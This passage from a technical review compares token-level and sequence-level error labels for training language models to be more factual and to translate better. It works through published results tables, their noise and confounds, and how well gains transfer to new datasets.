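For Qwen and Gemma, TLDR provides a closer comparison with SOPL because it classifies tokens as TOPL does but trains all the layers, at the same learning rate as SOPL. On the new datasets, it beats SOPL by only 0.010 with Qwen and 0.017 with Gemma. With Llama, TOPL and SOPL already train the same layers at the same learning rate, and the gap is 0.048. With the layers matched, the average advantage of token labels across the three models falls from 0.034 to 0.025, although the batch sizes still differ.

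It is hard to tell how much of this is noise, because Huang and colleagues report a spread for most methods, presumably from repeated runs, but not for SOPL or DPO. TLDR's score with Qwen varies by 0.013, more than its lead over SOPL. TOPL's score with Llama varies by only 0.001, so the 0.048 gap is the most convincing of the three, unless SOPL is much less stable.

SOPL may also be a weak example of sequence-level training. About a third of the tokens in the FAVA training set are labelled as corrupted, so a corrupted summary probably contains several errors. A classifier can reject the summary by finding one obvious error and missing the subtle ones, while TOPL has to find them all. The whole-summary label would be much harder to predict if a summary's only error were one wrong month.

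Another possible explanation for the gap is that TOPL has more terms in its loss. A 100-token summary provides 100 labels for TOPL but only one for SOPL. Copying each summary's label onto all its tokens would give SOPL as many terms without adding information about where the errors are. If this closed most of the gap, the location of the errors would matter less than it seems to.

### Better transfer or better training?

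TOPL's lead over SOPL is about twice as large on FAVA as on the new datasets:

| Model | TOPL minus SOPL, FAVA | TOPL minus SOPL, new | TOPL minus DPO, FAVA | TOPL minus DPO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.057 | +0.029 | +0.019 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.078 | +0.048 | +0.027 | +0.006 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.076 | +0.024 | −0.036 | +0.028 |

So TOPL is clearly better than SOPL on new documents, but the comparison gives no reason to think that token labels transfer better than sequence labels. The comparison with DPO is mixed. TOPL gains ground on the new datasets with Qwen and especially Gemma, but loses most of its lead with Llama. (Equal differences may not mean the same thing on datasets of different difficulty, so these changes are only a rough guide.)

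The RLFH results for reinforcement learning are similar. Llama trained on HotpotQA with claim-level rewards scored 4.6 points higher on that dataset than Llama trained with a whole-response reward, and 2.8 and 4.2 points higher on the two datasets not used in training.

### Shorter summaries or lenient scoring?

A model can look more factual by writing less, so Huang and colleagues compared the length of TOPL's summaries with SFT's. With Qwen and Llama, TOPL's were often shorter. With Gemma, they averaged 4.6 sentences, compared with 4.5 for SFT and 3.5 for the untrained model. TOPL was still more factual than SFT with Gemma, so brevity alone can't explain that result.

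The check leaves out SOPL, though, so it doesn't rule out length as an explanation for the gap between token and sequence labels. Sentence counts also don't show whether a summary covers the main points, because a model could write the same number of sentences and fill them with safer, less useful details.

Averaging over sentences encourages this kind of padding, as claim-based rewards do, while scoring the summary as a single unit removes the incentive. When Huang and colleagues scored whole summaries for some of the methods, TOPL had the highest score on the new datasets with all three models, and on FAVA with Qwen and Llama. The results therefore don't seem to depend much on how the scores are combined.

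Both evaluations use the same verifier, so any systematic mistakes it makes affect both. But the models' training labels came from planted errors, so unlike in the BALTO experiments, the models could not learn directly what the verifier accepts.

### Does better separation explain the results?

Huang and colleagues suggest that TOPL does well on new datasets because it teaches the model to represent correct and incorrect tokens differently. They support this with the AUROC test described earlier, which measures how well the LoRA matrix $A$ separates the two. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B beside the FAVA scores. The scores for the new datasets differ slightly from those in the main comparison, perhaps because they come from single runs.

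| Method | AUROC | New datasets | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPL | 0.606 | 0.843 | 0.812 |
| DPO | 0.626 | 0.847 | 0.849 |
| SFT | 0.627 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| TOPL | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.869 |

The four methods rank in the same order by AUROC as by their scores on new datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But SOPL, DPO and SFT are within 0.021 of each other on AUROC, and each value has a spread of about 0.065, so their order means little. The only remaining evidence is that TOPL scores higher than the other three on both measures.

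AUROC follows the FAVA scores almost as well. Only DPO and SFT swap places in the ranking, and their AUROC values differ by less than 0.001. Better separation may therefore go with greater factuality in general rather than with better transfer. Huang and colleagues also tested the relationship on only one model.

TLDR would be a good test of the explanation. It trains the model on the same kind of classification, so it should also separate the tokens well, yet with Qwen it scores about the same as SFT on the new datasets. If its AUROC is close to TOPL's, separating the tokens well isn't enough to improve generalisation. Unlikelihood training with Llama would test the opposite case, since it slightly beats TOPL without training a classifier.

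Their other explanation is that TOPL avoids SFT's pressure to imitate the training summaries. This may be part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because SOPL avoids that pressure too and has the lowest average score of the classification methods.

### From short questions to biographies

Gu and colleagues tested transfer with sentence-level labels. Mask-DPO beat ordinary DPO on questions about topics that were absent from training, so this result required some generalisation.

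They also had the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 183 biographies, without training it on any. They report no score on this task for ordinary DPO with the same labels. The nearest comparison is FactTune, which also uses DPO on whole responses but chooses its pairs with FactScore.

| Training | FactScore (%) | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| FactTune | 38.0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
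| Mask-DPO | 39.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |

The fact figures are counts per biography. The percentages don't match the ratio of the counts, presumably because the percentages are averages over responses. Mask-DPO's improvement carries over to biographies, where FactScore rose by about 30% relative to the untrained model, almost the same proportion as on the original kind of question.

The results don't show that sentence labels transfer better than response labels. Mask-DPO leads FactTune by 1.4 points on biographies, compared with 2.9 points by the same measure on the original questions, but the two methods use different labellers. The labeller alone can matter a great deal. On the original questions, ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2 labels scored 68.4 by ANAH-v2's own measure, compared with 56.8 for FactTune.

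Mask-DPO also achieved its score partly by stating fewer facts. Its biographies contained half as many wrong facts but also over a quarter fewer correct ones, while FactTune lost only about 5% of the correct facts. On the original questions, Mask-DPO had barely changed the number of correct facts, so that result didn't predict this loss. Whether its biographies are better depends on how much a reader minds missing facts.

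Gu and colleagues also tested performance in mathematics, science and programming. Scores fell from 52.7 to 47.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and rose from 26.8 to 31.8 on GPQA. The other three benchmarks changed by less than 3 points. These results suggest that training on factuality has limited effects on other abilities, but they don't show whether finer labels help preserve those abilities, because there was no comparison with ordinary DPO.

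### More topics or more questions?

The variety of the training data may affect transfer as much as the labels do. Gu and colleagues started with 2,682 topics and three questions per topic, then reduced the data either by dropping whole topics or by keeping every topic and asking fewer questions about each. The scores are ANAH-v2 percentages on unseen topics.

| Share of the data | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
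|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Two thirds | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| All | 77.5 | 77.5 |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics scored 4.0 points higher with a third of the data and 1.5 points higher with two thirds. Gu and colleagues also note that the score rises faster as they add topics than as they add questions, but this adds no further evidence because both columns end with the same dataset, so the one that starts lower has to rise faster.

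In the same table, Mask-DPO with one question per topic scored 69.0, about the same as ordinary DPO with three. On this test, sentence labels helped roughly as much as tripling the number of questions. But Mask-DPO with a third of the topics scored below ordinary DPO with all of them, so finer labels didn't make up for covering fewer topics.

New topics also benefit more when they resemble the training topics. Gu and colleagues split the training topics into a half nearer the test topics and a half farther away, measuring distance with the trained model's own representations. Llama scored 73.4 after training on the near half and 68.9 after training on the far half, while InternLM2-7B scored 67.4 and 65.0. Two random halves differed by less than 1 point for both models, as did most of the splits based on another model's representations. A test on unseen topics can therefore overestimate a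 method's performance on topics less like the training data.

They think that training changes how the model organises its knowledge, so a correction to one topic spreads to related topics. To test this, they sampled up to 256 responses per question and kept the most factual. The trained model stayed ahead, which they take as evidence that training did more than make good responses more likely. But its lead shrank from 22.9 points with one response to 13.1 points with 256, so the result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that training only made good responses more likely.

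The source of the labels has to transfer too. Gu and colleagues also tried SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate token-level rewards. It scored 58.5, ten points below ordinary DPO. They suspect the separate model had not learned to judge this kind of question.

### Evidence from translation

Translation is a useful second task because there are both human and automatic labels for error spans. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with TOPL on labelled translations from MLQE-PE and tested it on FLORES-Plus, another translation dataset, in the same four language pairs. TOPL scored 0.9300 on XCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality, compared with 0.9226 for TLDR, 0.9192 for SFT and 0.8972 for unlikelihood training.

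TOPL can therefore work on more than one task. But this result came from a new training run with new labels, so it doesn't show that a model trained to summarise faithfully also translates better. Nor does it show that token labels beat sequence labels, because the comparison leaves out SOPL and DPO. Unlikelihood training also used token labels and did worse than SFT. TOPL's lead over SFT was about 0.01 on both datasets, so again it didn't grow on new data.

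*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compares token and sentence rewards directly, using PPO. XCOMET marked each translation's errors and rated their severity, and the model received either a separate reward for each token or one weighted average for the sentence. The paper repeats the comparison with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. The table gives scores out of 100 from COMET-22, another learned quality metric.

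| Test set and direction | Model | Error spans, sentence reward | Error spans, token reward | BLEU, sentence reward | BLEU, token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT18, English–German | NLLB | 87.10 | 88.27 | 87.31 | 87.15 |
| WMT18, German–English | NLLB | 87.21 | 87.91 | 87.26 | 87.29 |
| IWSLT2017, English–French | NLLB | 86.08 | 87.17 | 86.04 | 86.00 |
| IWSLT2017, French–English | NLLB | 88.31 | 88.46 | 88.22 | 88.21 |
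| WMT24, English–German | NLLB | 65.40 | 66.43 | 65.50 | 65.49 |
| WMT24, English–German | Tower | 72.41 | 74.66 | 72.26 | 72.22 |
| WMT24, English–German | Gemma | 70.39 | 71.12 | 69.96 | 70.02 |

Token rewards from error spans did better in all seven comparisons, while token rewards from BLEU made almost no difference. More frequent rewards are evidently not enough; they must also be accurate for individual tokens. For NLLB's English–German translations, the gain was nearly as large on the newer WMT24 test set (1.03 points) as on WMT18 (1.17 points), which matches the training data.

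Human raters favoured token rewards in only one of two tests. Two professional translators rated 200 of NLLB's WMT18 translations and gave the token-reward model an average of 61.5 out of 100, against 62.2 for a model trained with XCOMET's ordinary sentence score. On WMT24, with the Tower model, token rewards scored 82.6 against 80.3, and their lead was larger on longer texts. Length may explain the different results, because the WMT18 sentences are shorter and a single reward gives less information about each token as the text grows. But the two tests also used different models.

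The reward value given to each label mattered as much as the granularity. Ramos and colleagues' best scheme gave 8 points to a correct token and 4, 2 and 1 to tokens in minor, major and critical errors. It scored 87.17 on English–French, compared with 86.08 for the sentence reward and 85.87 for a simple token scheme of 1 for correct tokens and −1 for wrong ones. The simple scheme is the closest to the binary labels researchers use for hallucination, so the gains from graded translation errors may not carry over to factuality.

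Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, compared the two granularities on fixed text. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the survey of credit assignment.) Their labels came from professional translators who had marked errors in entries to the 2020 and 2021 WMT translation competitions. Their method, training with annotations (TWA), works as follows:

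- It raises the probability of the tokens before the first error, as SFT does.
- It lowers the probability of each marked span as a unit, so the model can learn which words in the span to avoid.
- It ignores correct tokens after the first error, because they follow text that the model should not write.

TWA-seq, the sequence-level version of TWA, raises the probability of translations without errors and lowers the probability of translations with errors. On the 2023 competition's English–German texts, TWA scored 0.513 on COMET, an older quality score from the same family, and TWA-seq scored 0.485. On Chinese–English, the scores were 0.290 and 0.284, a difference that was not statistically significant.

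TWA-seq is at a disadvantage because its loss formula lets it learn very little from translations with errors. Both versions use the unlikelihood loss, which pushes against a piece of text with probability $p$ in proportion to $p/(1-p)$. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token span has a probability of 0.51 and gets a factor of about 1. A whole translation of 40 tokens, roughly the average length in the training data, has a probability of about 0.0001 and gets almost no push.

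A fairer sequence-level baseline is SFT on error-free translations alone, which scored 0.499 on English–German and 0.289 on Chinese–English. TWA beat it by 0.014 on one language pair and by almost nothing on the other. DPO did worse than both, but Zhang and colleagues had to build its preference pairs from other systems' translations, and such off-policy pairs also worked badly for Mask-DPO.

The best way to use the labels also differed between the two language pairs. Ignoring the correct tokens after an error raised TWA's COMET score on English–German from 0.495 to 0.507, more than any other refinement, but lowered it on Chinese–English from 0.284 to 0.277.
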